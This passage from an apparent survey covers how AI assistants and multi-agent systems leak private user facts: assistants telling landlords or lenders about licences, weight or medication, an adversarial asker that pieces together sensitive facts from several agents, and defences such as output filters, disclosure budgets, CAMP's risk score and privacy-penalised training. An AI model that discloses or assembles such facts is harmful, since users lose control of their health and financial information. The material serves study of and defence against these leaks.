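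The score can only stay level or rise as tasks accumulate, so the size of the increase is more informative than the fact that it increased. The jump from one draft to five also shows that GPT-5 revealed different facts when it repeated the same task, so one run without a leak is weak evidence that other runs won't leak.

The accumulation here differs from Robin's because the 9.6% is a running total of separate disclosures. The model that checked the messages counted an attribute only if a message stated its whole value explicitly. In the published examples, assistants told a landlord about a suspended nursing licence, a loan officer about a weight loss from 102 to 85 kilograms, and a financial aid office about a new dose of blood pressure medicine. None of the disclosures depended on combining messages, so a good enough check of each message could have caught them all. The messages also went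 to different people, so usually no single recipient would have the full set.

Under the strict rule, the score leaves out facts that recipients could infer. If one of the attributes had been Paula's diabetes, the request for an insulin refrigerator would not have counted. Recipients could probably learn more from 40 messages than the score indicates, but the experiment can't measure how much more.

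The assistants often identified the relevant area of life but not the relevant details. GPT-5 gave the financial aid office 82% of the financial facts the office needed and 14% of those it didn't. Violations also rose steadily as the researchers added inappropriate facts to an assistant's memory while the number of necessary facts stayed the same.

Mireshghallah and colleagues tested GPT-5 with prompts that urged different degrees of caution and found that whenever violations fell, the model also shared fewer of the necessary facts. This seems to conflict with *InferPriv*, where a privacy instruction caused little loss of usefulness. The difference may be partly because *InferPriv* tested models that were about a year newer. Its tasks were also easier to satisfy, since a reply often only had to mention a clash of dates, while a typical task for GPT-5 required about seven separate facts.

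### When memory does the combining

A message can also state a fact that the assistant pieced together from several sessions. Yang and colleagues tested this with their 288 cases in which no single session contained the sensitive fact. In one case, four sessions together show that a user is repaying rent arrears under a scheme at a neighbourhood centre and when the next payment is due. The user later asks for a message telling a letting desk that a payment date has changed, and this message doesn't need to mention the scheme.

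In such cases, someone reading the user's sessions has to combine details from across them to make the inference, but someone reading the assistant's message can make it from that message alone if it includes the scheme, the centre and the date. A filter on outgoing messages can then catch the disclosure without access to the history.

Yang and colleagues tried such a filter. A second model read each answer alongside information about what the task permitted, then deleted the offending words or blocked the answer. Full disclosures fell from more than 10% of cases to zero with A-Mem and 0.3% with MemGPT. Task completion rose from about 20% to 28%, but mainly because some tasks counted as complete only if the answer left out unrelated personal information.

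Masking personal details in the stored notes also reduced full disclosures to zero, but task completion fell to between 5% and 7%. Giving the assistant only the most relevant note prevented full disclosures just as well and reduced task completion less. Both methods withhold pieces of information from the assistant, whereas the filter lets the assistant use them and checks its output.

The filter has two weaknesses. It depends on a correct account of what each task permits, and the scores count only complete statements of the fact. An assistant that revealed the centre in one message and the date in another might pass both times.

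### Harmless parts held by separate agents

Companies increasingly divide work among several AI agents, which pass information to each other. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, ran 485 scenarios with different numbers and arrangements of agents. The overall rate at which protected facts appeared in the agents' communications stayed between 61% and 63%. But disclosure to the additional agents rose from zero, when there were none, to 52% as the arrangements grew. Their remedy checks whether each recipient is allowed to receive each fact. It left about as much unauthorised disclosure (29%) as deleting every sensitive fact did (28%), but it kept 94% of the permitted disclosures, while deletion kept 21%.

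That remedy evaluates one fact at a time, so it can't stop someone from collecting harmless facts from several agents and combining them. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested this in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*. In one of their scenarios, one agent has customers' names, another has their purchases and a third has insurance claims. Someone who combined the three could conclude that a customer with no diagnosed heart condition is worried about having one.

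The experiments used 119 scenarios in which no agent alone had enough information to reveal the answer. Some combinations of their information revealed a sensitive fact, and others revealed a harmless, useful one. One model, Qwen3-32B, played the asker and received a correct plan in advance, so the results approximate what a well-prepared asker could learn. A sensitive request counted as blocked if the asker failed to work out the fact, and a harmless request counted as served if the asker got the right answer.

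They compared several defences:

- With **plain reasoning**, each agent thinks step by step about the request but knows nothing about sensitive combinations or earlier requests.
- With **reasoning about the asker**, each agent estimates what the asker already knows and what another answer would let them infer.
- With a **joint decision**, the agents share their past requests and answers and then vote. A single vote to refuse is enough to block the request.
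- With **repeated voting**, one agent votes several times by itself, and again one refusal is enough.

| Agents' model | Defence | Sensitive requests blocked | Harmless requests served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Plain reasoning | 31% | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning about the asker | 89% | 57% |
| Qwen3-32B | Joint decision | 87% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | Repeated voting | 97% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Plain reasoning | 34% | 66% |
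| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning about the asker | 97% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Joint decision | 90% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Repeated voting | 93% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | Plain reasoning | 71% | 64% |
| GPT-5 | Reasoning about the asker | 94% | 62% |
| GPT-5 | Joint decision | 88% | 66% |
| GPT-5 | Repeated voting | 81% | 66% |

Plain reasoning gave Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro no real protection. The asker failed on sensitive and harmless requests equally often, 31% of the time with Qwen3-32B and 34% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The sensitive requests probably failed only because the asker made a mistake or an agent was unhelpful.

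Of the two main defences, reasoning about the asker blocked more sensitive requests, but it also made agents refuse more harmless ones. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of harmless requests served fell from 66% to 53%. The joint decision blocked slightly fewer sensitive requests and served more harmless ones. For the two weaker models, it served at least as many harmless requests as plain reasoning did without a defence. For GPT-5, the two defences performed about equally well overall, and the choice between them depends on whether leaks or refusals do more damage.

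A record of earlier requests helped only a model that could interpret it. Patil and colleagues gave some agents a list of sensitive combinations, with or without their own history of requests. Adding the history raised the share of sensitive requests that GPT-5 blocked from 76% to 92%, but lowered Qwen3-32B's share from 36% to 30%.

Agents using the main defences had that list too, which is a considerable advantage that an assistant in open conversation would lack. The joint decision also requires a shared log of what each agent has told the asker, and this log is itself sensitive because it collects the scattered pieces in one place.

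### A budget for outgoing facts

An assistant could also keep a running total. *PlanTwin* (2026) is a system in which an agent on the user's side asks a model in the cloud for help with planning. A gatekeeper gives each kind of detail a cost that reflects how much it helps to identify the object it describes. If $B(o)$ is the total cost of what the cloud model has already learned about object $o$, and $\Delta(o)$ is the cost of the next release, the gatekeeper allows the release only if

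$$B(o) + \Delta(o) \le \tau(o),$$

where $\tau(o)$ is the limit for that object. With a limit of 10, for example, the gatekeeper would allow three details that cost 3 each and refuse a fourth. Repeating a detail costs nothing, because only new information counts.

This resembles the privacy budget in differential privacy, but it lacks the guarantee because someone has to choose the scores. Like any sum of separate scores, it works reasonably well for clues that add up, such as Robin's, but it can miss linked facts, such as the appointment in suite 410 and the tenant directory.

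### Training an agent against someone who reads its searches

A model that reads the whole series could notice such links. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) used such a model to train a research agent to reveal less in its web searches. The agent answers chains of questions using a company's private documents and the public web. It often needs a private figure, such as a grocery chain's online growth, to find the right web page. An observer, who might work for the search provider, reads all the searches for one task in order but never sees the documents or the agent's answers.

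The benchmark has 1,001 of these tasks. The observer is a language model that tries to guess the agent's research questions, answer specific questions about the company and make true, unprompted claims about it. The main leakage score is the share of tasks in which at least one of the observer's answers or claims is fully or partly right.

Running a large model as the observer throughout training would have been too expensive. The researchers therefore collected 26,734 of its judgements and trained a small model to predict them. It estimates $P$, the probability that a list of searches reveals something private. For each new batch of searches $w$, two costs follow:

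$$c_{\text{direct}} = \max(0,\ P(w) - 0.5)$$

$$c_{\text{mosaic}} = \max\bigl(0,\ P(W) - \max(P(W \setminus w),\ 0.5)\bigr)$$

$W$ is the new batch of searches together with recent earlier batches, and $W \setminus w$ is the earlier batches alone. The direct cost penalises a batch for being revealing by itself, and the mosaic cost penalises it for what it adds to what the earlier batches reveal. Training subtracts the larger cost from the agent's reward for finding the right documents.

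In Robin's example, the direct cost would be zero for every request, because no single request gives a probability above 50%. The mosaic cost would also be zero for the first two requests. The cheese question raises the total from 20% to 55% and would have a mosaic cost of 0.05. The ski trip raises it from 55% to 79% and would have a mosaic cost of 0.24. The mosaic cost therefore applies to the requests that make the inference possible, even though each is harmless alone.

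These are the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model:

| Version of the agent | Whole task solved | Tasks with leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 34% |
| Trained for the task only | 59% | 52% |
| Trained with the privacy penalty | 58% | 6.5% |
| Trained with the penalty, all names removed from searches | 53% | 1.1% |

Training for the task alone increased leakage, partly because the agent searched more. The penalty removed most of the leakage and kept nearly all the improvement in task success. Telling the untrained agent to be careful reduced leakage only to 25.5%. A different observer, Claude Opus 4.7, found more leakage in every version but the same pattern: 52% before training, 76% after training for the task alone and 14% with the penalty.

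The researchers also trained agents with only part of the penalty. Leakage was 15.1% when they penalised only each batch's own leakage, 14.5% when they penalised only what a batch added beyond that, and 6.5% with the full penalty. Task success was about the same in all three. This is good evidence that checking the series adds something to checking each batch. It doesn't show what share of leaks depended on combining searches, because the observer never judged the searches individually. A batch can also contain several searches, so even penalising each batch's own leakage covers some combinations.

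The trained agent protected the company even though it searched more, making 5.1 searches per task compared with 3.8 before training. It named the company in 17% of its searches, down from 43%, and included a percentage in 5%, down from 17%. Much of the protection seems to have come from no longer connecting the facts to the company. Yang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they removed shared names from an assistant's notes.

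The small model used for the penalty missed about a quarter of the leaks that the large one had found, and more than a third of its alarms were false. It compared each batch only with searches for the current question and the one before, so it could miss links to much earlier searches.

The secrets in the study belong to companies: training budgets, customer satisfaction rates and dates of planned projects. The researchers could list these facts in advance from the documents, and they used the list to train the small model. They counted all the facts as equally sensitive, and nobody checked this by hand for each one. The results therefore support the training method more than any claim about how much users' searches reveal. An agent can hide a company by leaving its name out of a search, but when a user is signed in to an account, the account connects all their searches whatever the assistant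 writes.

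## A running risk score for a conversation

An assistant's operator can also keep a running total of what users reveal in their messages. *CAMP* (Panjwani, 2026) proposes a program that scores a conversation after every message and replaces the user's real details with invented ones once the score reaches a threshold. The program extends Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for masking personal details in text.

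### How a message filter masks personal details

According to Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer*, Presidio runs a set of "recognizers" over a text, and each looks for one or more kinds of detail. Suppose a user writes "I'm Robin Hale from Leeds, my number is 0113 496 0000":

1. One recognizer uses named-entity recognition, in which a trained model labels the names of people, places and organisations. It labels "Robin Hale" as a person and "Leeds" as a location. Another recognizer matches the digits to the pattern of a phone number.
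2. Each finding has a confidence score, which nearby words can raise. Here the word "number" makes a phone number more likely.
3. Presidio drops any finding below a minimum confidence that Microsoft lets the operator set.
4. A second module replaces the remaining findings with placeholders such as PERSON, LOCATION and PHONE.

A higher minimum masks fewer harmless words but misses more real details. Microsoft notes that every method of finding personal data involves this trade-off.

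Presidio processes each message separately. If the user gives a name in one message and an employer four messages later, it can mask both, but it has no record that they came from the same conversation. The program that calls Presidio can keep its own table of replacements so that a name always gets the same label, as tau-eval's *Source code for tau_eval.models.presidio* does. This table doesn't measure how much the details reveal together.

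Presidio also isn't designed to find most of Robin's clues, since Microsoft defines an entity as text that can identify someone directly. Presidio found 0.9% of the clues it should have reported in *QuasiLeak-Bench*, a set of messages with clues that reveal little until they are combined. The test is a little unfair, because the benchmark assumes that a program like Presidio has already removed the direct identifiers.

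Language models protect single texts better than pattern matching does. In *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder*, Grötzner and Tippe had a model rewrite prompts according to written privacy rules before the prompts left a company. The model neutralised 90% of the risks to trade secrets, while pattern matching neutralised less than 5%. But *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) points out that earlier tools of this kind, including Rescriber, protect only a single request and its response.

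### How CAMP keeps score

Panjwani considers an assistant that sends the whole conversation so far to an outside language model every time the user writes. Anyone who can read the logs of these requests could combine the details in them. In one example, a bank customer gives a name in turn 2, a city in turn 4, an employer in turn 5 and an income in turn 7.

CAMP sits between the user and the outside model:

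1. An extractor finds personal details in each new message. It consists of Presidio plus extra patterns for salaries, parts of account numbers and street addresses.
2. A registry stores each detail, its type and the turn in which it first appeared.
3. A graph links every two types of detail that have appeared in the same session.
4. A formula turns the graph into a score.
5. If the score reaches the threshold, CAMP replaces the real details throughout the history. Leeds might become York, and it stays York in every message. When the model's answer mentions York, CAMP changes it back to Leeds before the user sees it.

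CAMP also blocks a few details, such as social security and credit card numbers, from the first message onwards, whatever the score.

The score after turn $t$ is

$$\text{CPE}(t) = \sum_{v} w(v)\,\bigl(1 + \alpha \deg(v)\bigr).$$

CPE stands for "cumulative PII exposure", where PII is personally identifiable information. The sum covers each type of detail $v$ seen so far. The weight $w(v)$ is higher for more sensitive types: 0.50 for a location, 0.60 for a name and 0.85 for a medical condition. The term $\deg(v)$ is the number of other types linked to $v$, and the constant $\alpha$ sets how much those links count. Panjwani used $\alpha = 0.3$ throughout and a main threshold of 2.0.

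| Details so far | Sum of weights | Links per type | Multiplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.60 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Name and location | 1.10 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.43 |
| Name, location and medical condition | 1.95 | 2 | 1.6 | 3.12 |

A name and a location stay below the threshold, and the medical condition takes the score well past it.

The graph adds less than one might expect. Because CAMP links every pair of types in the session, each of $n$ types always has $n-1$ links, and the formula reduces to

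$$\text{CPE} = \bigl(1 + \alpha(n-1)\bigr)\sum_v w(v).$$

The score therefore depends only on the weights and on how many types have appeared. Two pairs of facts with the same weights count equally, even if one pair is more revealing.

This has some odd results at a threshold of 2.0. Any three of the 11 types with listed weights reach it, even the three with the lowest weights (an organisation, a location and an IP address, which score 2.08). A single request to draft an email to Anna at Siemens in Berlin would score 2.24 and trigger the replacement. An email address and a phone number score 2.02, so an ordinary email signature would trigger it too. But "I'm Robin Hale and I have epilepsy" scores only 1.89, so CAMP would forward it unchanged.

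### Four invented conversations

Panjwani tested CAMP on four synthetic conversations, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the outside model. The table shows the turn in which CAMP stepped in at each of three thresholds. The last column shows the result of applying the published formula to the types of detail listed for each conversation.

| Conversation | Turns | Threshold 1.5 | Threshold 2.0 | Threshold 2.5 | Final score reported | Final score from formula |
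|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 8 | Turn 4 | Turn 4 | Turn 4 | 6.82 | 8.03 |
| Hiring | 7 | Turn 2 | Turn 2 | Turn 2 | 9.25 | – |
| Finance | 8 | Turn 2 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | 8.03 | – |
| General | 10 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Turn 5 | 7.48 | 9.13 |

The published formula and weights don't reproduce the reported scores for two of the four conversations. The healthcare conversation contains a name, a location, a date of birth, a medical condition and an email address. Their weights add up to 3.65, and the multiplier for five types is 2.2, which gives 8.03 instead of the reported 6.82. The general conversation's score doesn't match either. The other two can't be checked because the paper gives no weights for age or account numbers. All the scores are far above the threshold, so CAMP would have intervened either way.

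Changing the threshold made little difference. Panjwani suggests that the healthcare conversation has a "natural accumulation cliff" at turn 4. But the formula alone can produce such a cliff. In the worked example, one more detail raised the score from 1.43 to 3.12, past all three thresholds at once.

By Panjwani's count, ordinary Presidio exposed between three and six types of detail per conversation to the outside model, and CAMP exposed none. The zero is hard to accept, because CAMP forwards messages unchanged until the score reaches the threshold, so any details from earlier turns are already in the logs. Replacing them later changes only what CAMP sends next. Someone reading the logs could compare the two versions of an early message and learn that "Daniel from York" is really Robin from Leeds, much as a reader could combine the two differently redacted copies of the message to Colin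 Powell. CAMP could avoid this by replacing real details with invented ones from the first message onward, but then it wouldn't need a score.

Panjwani also reports that the answers remained coherent and that users never saw an invented detail, but gives no ratings of answer quality. Consistent replacements may well keep a conversation more coherent than the anonymization in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, which compared it with changing the assistant's replies. Changing a name back is easy, but anything the model worked out from an invented detail stays wrong. If Robin asks for restaurants in Lisbon and CAMP sends "Porto", Robin will get a list of restaurants in Porto under the heading "Lisbon". An invented salary would spoil a mortgage calculation in the same way.

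### Stated facts and implied ones

CAMP counts the types of fact that users state, which is a poor guide to what someone could infer. If its extractor treats Robin's queasy stomach as a medical condition and the ski resort as a location, the whole evening scores 1.76, and the question about cheese adds nothing to the score. Someone with a stomach bug and the same holiday plans would get the same score. Each type also counts only once, so a user who mentions five medical conditions scores no higher than a user who mentions one.

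Panjwani acknowledges that CAMP misses implied facts, such as when someone describes their workplace without naming their employer, and suggests that a small model running locally could look for them. The weights are also a matter of judgement. The experiments don't show that people with higher scores are easier to identify, because nobody tried to identify anyone from the conversations.

According to the paper, no single message in the four conversations would trigger an ordinary filter. But CAMP's own extractor recognises the details one message at a time, mostly with Presidio, and an operator can add CAMP's extra patterns to an ordinary filter. That filter could then mask each name, city and salary as it arrived. A running score has an advantage over such a filter because it can leave a lone city in place until other details make it risky. Still, deciding when to mask details that a filter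 can already detect is different from detecting a fact that only the combination reveals.

CAMP also resets its score to zero with each session. It would therefore lose the score between the sessions that together reveal a fact in Yang and colleagues' test cases, which are three or four weeks apart. Panjwani wrote all four conversations to accumulate personal details, so there were no harmless ones in which to count false alarms.

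### A similar score with harmless conversations

In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) built 1,200 eight-turn conversations. Half gradually became harmful, and the other half were harmless counterparts on the same topics. In a third of the harmful conversations, the user collected facts about another person from the assistant, piece by piece. Those conversations involve what an assistant gives out rather than what users reveal about themselves, but the problem of adding up small disclosures is similar.

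Their simplest score is a weighted sum of three measures: how far the conversation has moved from its starting topic, how much the assistant has disclosed, and whether the assistant has become less likely to refuse. To measure disclosure, the program has a list of attributes for each person, such as employer, location and schedule, and squares the share the assistant has revealed. Before weighting for sensitivity, half a profile therefore counts a quarter as much as a full one. Unlike CAMP's score, this one keeps track of whom the facts are about.

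The score performed poorly. With the threshold set to catch 90% of harmful conversations, it also flagged 66.7% of harmless ones. Leaving out the disclosure measure reduced this to 39.2%.

The score did worst on conversations that collected facts piece by piece. Given one harmful and one harmless conversation of this kind, it ranked the harmful one higher only about 16% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The matching harmless conversations were about historical figures such as Marie Curie, and they mentioned so many people and places that the program counted more disclosures in them than in the conversations about private individuals. An older language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the full transcripts and ranked every pair correctly.

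Counting names and places was clearly the wrong method here, but the test was also easy for a reader, because anyone who recognises Marie Curie knows that the facts of her life are public. Harmless conversations about private people would have been much harder to tell apart from harmful ones.

### Programs that read the whole conversation

A language model could also look for implied facts directly. *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling and LLM Routing* (Langiu, 2026) proposes a small local model that checks the entire conversation history for secrets that an outside model could piece together. But the main test counted only secrets written out in single prompts, and the model let through 420 of 3,250. The paper's result for a 15-turn conversation is a theoretical projection.

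*Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* (2026) uses a guard model that reads the conversation history before an agent sends a message and blocks the message if it shares or implies something it shouldn't. The guard's instructions cover what the latest message reveals, but not what a recipient could infer by combining it with earlier messages.

Robin's case needs something more like the system in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026). Its "Reflective Layer" takes a user's exported chat history, extracts facts from the messages, groups related facts from different times, and generates inferences that go beyond them. Each inference has a confidence score, a sensitivity score and links to the messages behind it. For Robin, it might infer a probable pregnancy and link to the requests about wine and cheese. The system shows its inferences to the user but doesn't block or rewrite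 anything. A researcher could use the links to test each message alone and find out whether the inference was aggregate-only.

*QuasiLeak-Bench* gives some idea of how well models can find such groups of clues, at least within one message. A detector scores 100 if it finds every complete group that the sender wants to hide, names the attribute each group reveals and reports nothing else.

| Detector | Score |
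|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.4 |
| Best untrained model small enough for a home computer's graphics card | 24.2 |
| People without help | 23.0 |
| Small model trained on similar messages | 79.8 |

The messages also contained harmless details that resembled clues, and GPT-5.6 Sol marked only 2% of these details. People who could see suggestions from Claude Opus 5 scored 53.7, worse than the 60.1 Claude scored alone on the same messages.

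The strongest general models run on their providers' servers, so using one to check a private conversation means sending the conversation to the model's provider. A small trained model could run on the user's device instead.

### A running total with a guarantee

*DP-MemView* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) applies differential privacy to the answers an assistant draws from its memory. In the paper's example, an outside meal-planning app repeatedly asks a user's assistant for suggestions. None of the answers mentions diabetes, but they all favour meals that are good for blood sugar, so the app's operator can eventually guess that the user has diabetes.

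With DP-MemView, the model that writes the answers never sees the user's stored notes. A trusted program reads them and picks from a fixed list of instructions, such as one to give blood-sugar-conscious advice. It picks partly at random and adds the privacy loss from each choice to a running total for every sensitive attribute the notes might reveal. If the next choice would take any total above a cap $B$, the program uses a generic instruction instead.

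The cap limits what all the answers reveal together, as the total $\varepsilon$ does for a database. With $B = 2$, an observer who initially thought there was a 2% chance that Robin is pregnant could raise that estimate to at most 13%.

Kim and colleagues tested this with pairs of invented users whose notes differed only in what they revealed about one attribute. After 16 answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, a classifier predicted which users had the attribute. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.84 when the model had full access to the notes, 0.79 when a filter also checked each answer, and 0.49 with DP-MemView. With DP-MemView, the answers used relevant personal information almost as well as with full access (0.51 compared with 0.52), and better than with no notes at all (0.43).

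The guarantee doesn't cover what users type themselves. It also depends on a complete list of the notes that could reveal each attribute, alone or together. When the researchers made the program count notes that bore on several attributes toward only one of them, its running total for the attribute under test was 2.0 instead of the true 4.0. To protect Robin, someone would have to know in advance that a note about pasteurised cheese belongs on the list for pregnancy.

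## What a test of whole conversations needs

None of the studies so far scored ordinary conversations both turn by turn and as a whole, so their results don't show how often a sensitive inference depends on combining turns. The test described here would measure that. It was designed for this reference from methods that earlier researchers used separately, and it has no results yet.

### Scoring each turn, each prefix and the whole

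The tester needs conversations from users whose attributes the tester already knows, either from a questionnaire or because the users are simulated. An inference model, meaning a language model that estimates how probable an attribute is, then reads each conversation in pieces:

1. It reads every turn alone and gives a probability for each attribute.
2. It reads each growing prefix: the first turn, the first two turns, the first three, and so on up to the whole conversation.
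3. For each attribute, the tester compares the score for the whole with the highest score of any single turn.
4. If no turn alone reaches the threshold and the whole does, the case counts as aggregate-only.

A conversation of $n$ turns takes $2n-1$ readings, because the first turn is also the first prefix, so a 20-turn conversation takes 39. The table shows five invented cases at a threshold of 75%.

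| User | Strongest turn alone | Whole conversation | First reaches 75% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, who is pregnant | 9% | 79% | Turn 4 | Aggregate-only |
| Cancer patient with an appointment in suite 410 | 2% | 96% | Turn 2 | Aggregate-only |
| User who asks about heartburn tablets at twenty weeks | 97% | 98% | Turn 1 | One turn is enough |
| User who asks the same, then mentions it is for a sister | 97% | 4% | Turn 1 | A later turn corrects the first |
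| User with no health insurance | 20% | 45% | Never | Not inferable |

The whole conversation supports three inferences, and two of them are aggregate-only. The tester should report "two of three at a threshold of 75%" and repeat the count at other thresholds, since it can go up or down. "Two of five" would be a different statistic, because its denominator also depends on how many inferences the tester included that even the whole conversation doesn't support.

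The fourth user shows that a conversation-level check can also rule out a sensitive inference. A turn-level check would treat this user as pregnant because it would fail to account for the information about the sister. The prefix scores show when a warning would still have been useful, which for Robin is before the ski trip comes up. A tester who looked only at finished conversations would miss both the point where the inference was ruled out and the period when a warning could have helped.

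A user's plain confirmation of the assistant's guess will look aggregate-only if the model reads it without the assistant's previous reply, which could distort the count. The tester should therefore show the model each turn together with the reply before it. If the assistant has memory, that reply may repeat a guess from an earlier session, so the tester also has to trace where the guess first appeared.

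Random errors work in the opposite direction. If the model wrongly scored a harmless turn above the threshold 2% of the time, a 20-turn conversation would have a 33% chance of containing at least one such error, which would make it look as if one turn was enough. Long conversations would therefore seem to contain fewer aggregate-only inferences than they do. Averaging several readings of each turn reduces the problem.

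The scores also have to be calibrated, so that among users with a score of about 80%, roughly 80% have the attribute. The tester can check this on a separate group of users, ideally with separate checks for single turns and whole conversations. A model that is underconfident about single turns and overconfident about whole conversations would produce aggregate-only cases through those errors alone.

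### Controls

Pozen complained that nobody could disprove the government's mosaic claims. Four controls give this test a fair chance of coming out negative.

The simplest control is to have the model guess from population rates without reading the conversation. If 92% of an assistant's users have health insurance, the guess "insured" passes a 75% threshold before the user types anything. Such cases can't be used to measure what the conversation reveals, so the tester should leave them out and report how much reading the conversation improves on the guess for the rest.

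Another control replaces some of the user's turns with similar turns from people who don't have the attribute. Robin's wine request might become someone else's request for a polite way to leave a party early, and the cheese question might become one about a lactose-free menu. The conversation stays the same length and is still about food and social plans. If the score stays near 79%, it depended mostly on the subject matter or the length of the text, not on Robin's clues.

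The tester can also remove one turn at a time. Removing the turn about queasy mornings lowers the probability that Robin is pregnant from 79% to 48%. Removing the cheese question lowers it to 42%, and removing either of the other two requests lowers it to 55%. The probability therefore exceeds a 75% threshold only when all four turns are included.

Removing one turn at a time can mislead the tester when clues repeat each other. If Robin had asked about pasteurised cheese twice, and the second question added nothing new, deleting either one would leave the score unchanged and both would look irrelevant. The tester would have to remove both questions together to see their effect. Rollings and Oard had the same problem with single redactions.

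Finally, the tester should repeat everything with a stronger inference model, which could raise or lower the count. The stronger model may infer a pregnancy from a conversation where the weaker one found nothing, which adds a case. It may also identify suite 410 of that building as an oncology clinic without the tenant directory, which removes a case because the appointment is then enough by itself. The tester has to run each model on both the single turns and the whole conversations, because using a weaker model for the turns than for the conversations would inflate the count. A published result should name the model and say whether it could search the web.

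### Too many combinations to try

Single turns and prefixes are only a few of the possible combinations of turns. If turns 2 and 19 together reveal the sensitive information, the prefix score jumps at turn 19, but the tester can't tell which of the 18 earlier turns the jump depended on.

A conversation of 20 turns has $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 subsets of turns. At one second per reading, scoring all of them would take 12 days for a single user. Scoring only the 190 pairs would take about three minutes. Pairs are enough to find a link such as the one between the appointment and the directory, but not Robin's pregnancy, because Robin's two strongest clues together reach only 29%.

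Random sampling can find larger groups of turns. Suppose that Robin's four requests are scattered among 16 irrelevant ones. The tester tosses a coin for each turn to decide whether to include it, scores the result, and does this 100 times. All four requests will appear together in about six of the samples, and the chance that they never do is about 0.2%. When a sample passes the threshold, the tester can delete its turns one by one, restoring any turn whose removal drops the score below the threshold. About ten more readings should reduce the sample to the turns that matter.

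Sampling works much less well for inferences that depend on many weak clues. If an inference needed ten particular turns, there is about a 91% chance that none of 100 samples would include all ten. Sampling also can't prove that no revealing combination exists. If all 100 samples stay below the threshold, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the subsets reach it, but 3% is still more than 31,000 subsets.

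Long histories need a coarser method. Eighty sessions of ten turns each contain 319,600 pairs of turns but only 3,160 pairs of sessions. The tester can score pairs of sessions first, then examine the turns in the pairs that produce an inference. This could still miss a fact if the clues to it are spread over ten sessions.

### Checking simulated users against real ones

Simulating the conversations makes the test practical, because the tester knows every attribute in advance and nobody's privacy is at risk. But simulation can also change the share of inferences that can be drawn only from several messages combined, which the test is supposed to measure.

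A model that plays a pregnant user has been told about the pregnancy and may reveal it in one message. This happened often in *QuasiLeak-Bench* when a model wrote clues that were meant to be weak. If the tester throws out those conversations, the rest will be aggregate-only because the tester selected them. When one language model writes the clues and another reads them, the writer will also probably choose clues that a similar model would associate with pregnancy, such as questions about cheese, while many real pregnant users ask about parking and spreadsheets. Using models from different companies helps only a little, because they have learned from much the same text.

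Simulated users may also leave out everyday details, as they did in the mental health study by Wang, Keedy and colleagues. A test that relied on those users would have found no pregnancy inferences.

Human readers can catch some of these faults. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, had GPT-4o write short texts in which an unusual name could belong to a person or to something else, such as a mineral. Two people independently judged whether each text made sense both ways, and the researchers chose from the texts on which both agreed. They also surveyed 204 people, who recognised only about two-thirds of the unusual names as human. This shows that people make some of the models' mistakes on these texts too.

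The most direct check for conversations is to run the same test on consenting users who have filled in a questionnaire, and compare the shares. The group has to be fairly large. If 2% of users are pregnant, 300 volunteers will include about six who are pregnant, too few to estimate how many of their pregnancies show only when messages are combined. The volunteers may also write more carefully than usual because they know researchers will read their chats.

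### Why most alerts may be false

A company that finds many aggregate-only inferences may want a detector that flags such conversations as they happen. The detector's usefulness depends heavily on how rare those conversations are.

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 conversations (1%) contain a true case. A detector with 90% sensitivity finds 900 of them and misses 100. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, it also flags 4,950 of the other 99,000 conversations. Only 900 of its 5,850 alerts, about 15%, are correct.

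| True cases among 100,000 conversations | False-alarm rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 1% | 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 900 | 99 | 90% |
| 50% | 5% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% |

The last row shows the same detector on a test set in which half of the conversations are true cases. Mishra and colleagues divided their conversations this way, which is convenient for comparing methods. But a developer who saw that 95% of alerts were correct on such a set could find that a much smaller share are correct with ordinary users.

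Running the detector after every turn makes false alarms more likely. If each check had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of harmless conversations would trigger at least one within 20 turns. The real figure would be lower because consecutive checks cover nearly the same text. Still, the tester should count false alarms per conversation and run the detector the way the company would.

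How much a false alarm matters depends on what follows it. If the assistant just avoids mentioning health in its next email, hardly anyone will notice, but a pop-up telling 4,950 people that their chats suggest a pregnancy would matter much more.

In this kind of test, a true case is a conversation that would lead an observer to a sensitive inference about the user, even if the inference is wrong. The tester therefore needs to count the inferences that the conversation supports and, separately, how many of those are correct.

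### What European law counts as sensitive

The test shows which inferences someone could make, but not which of them are failures. The law offers some guidance on that. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lists special categories of data, including health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Organisations may use such data only under specific exceptions, such as explicit consent.

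In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, held that the list also covers data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly. Lithuania required certain people connected with public funds to declare their interests, including information about a "spouse, cohabitee or partner", and published the declarations online. Someone who was sanctioned for not filing a declaration challenged the sanction. A partner's name can disclose a person's sexual orientation once a reader compares it with the person's own name. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, called the ruling a very broad interpretation of the GDPR.

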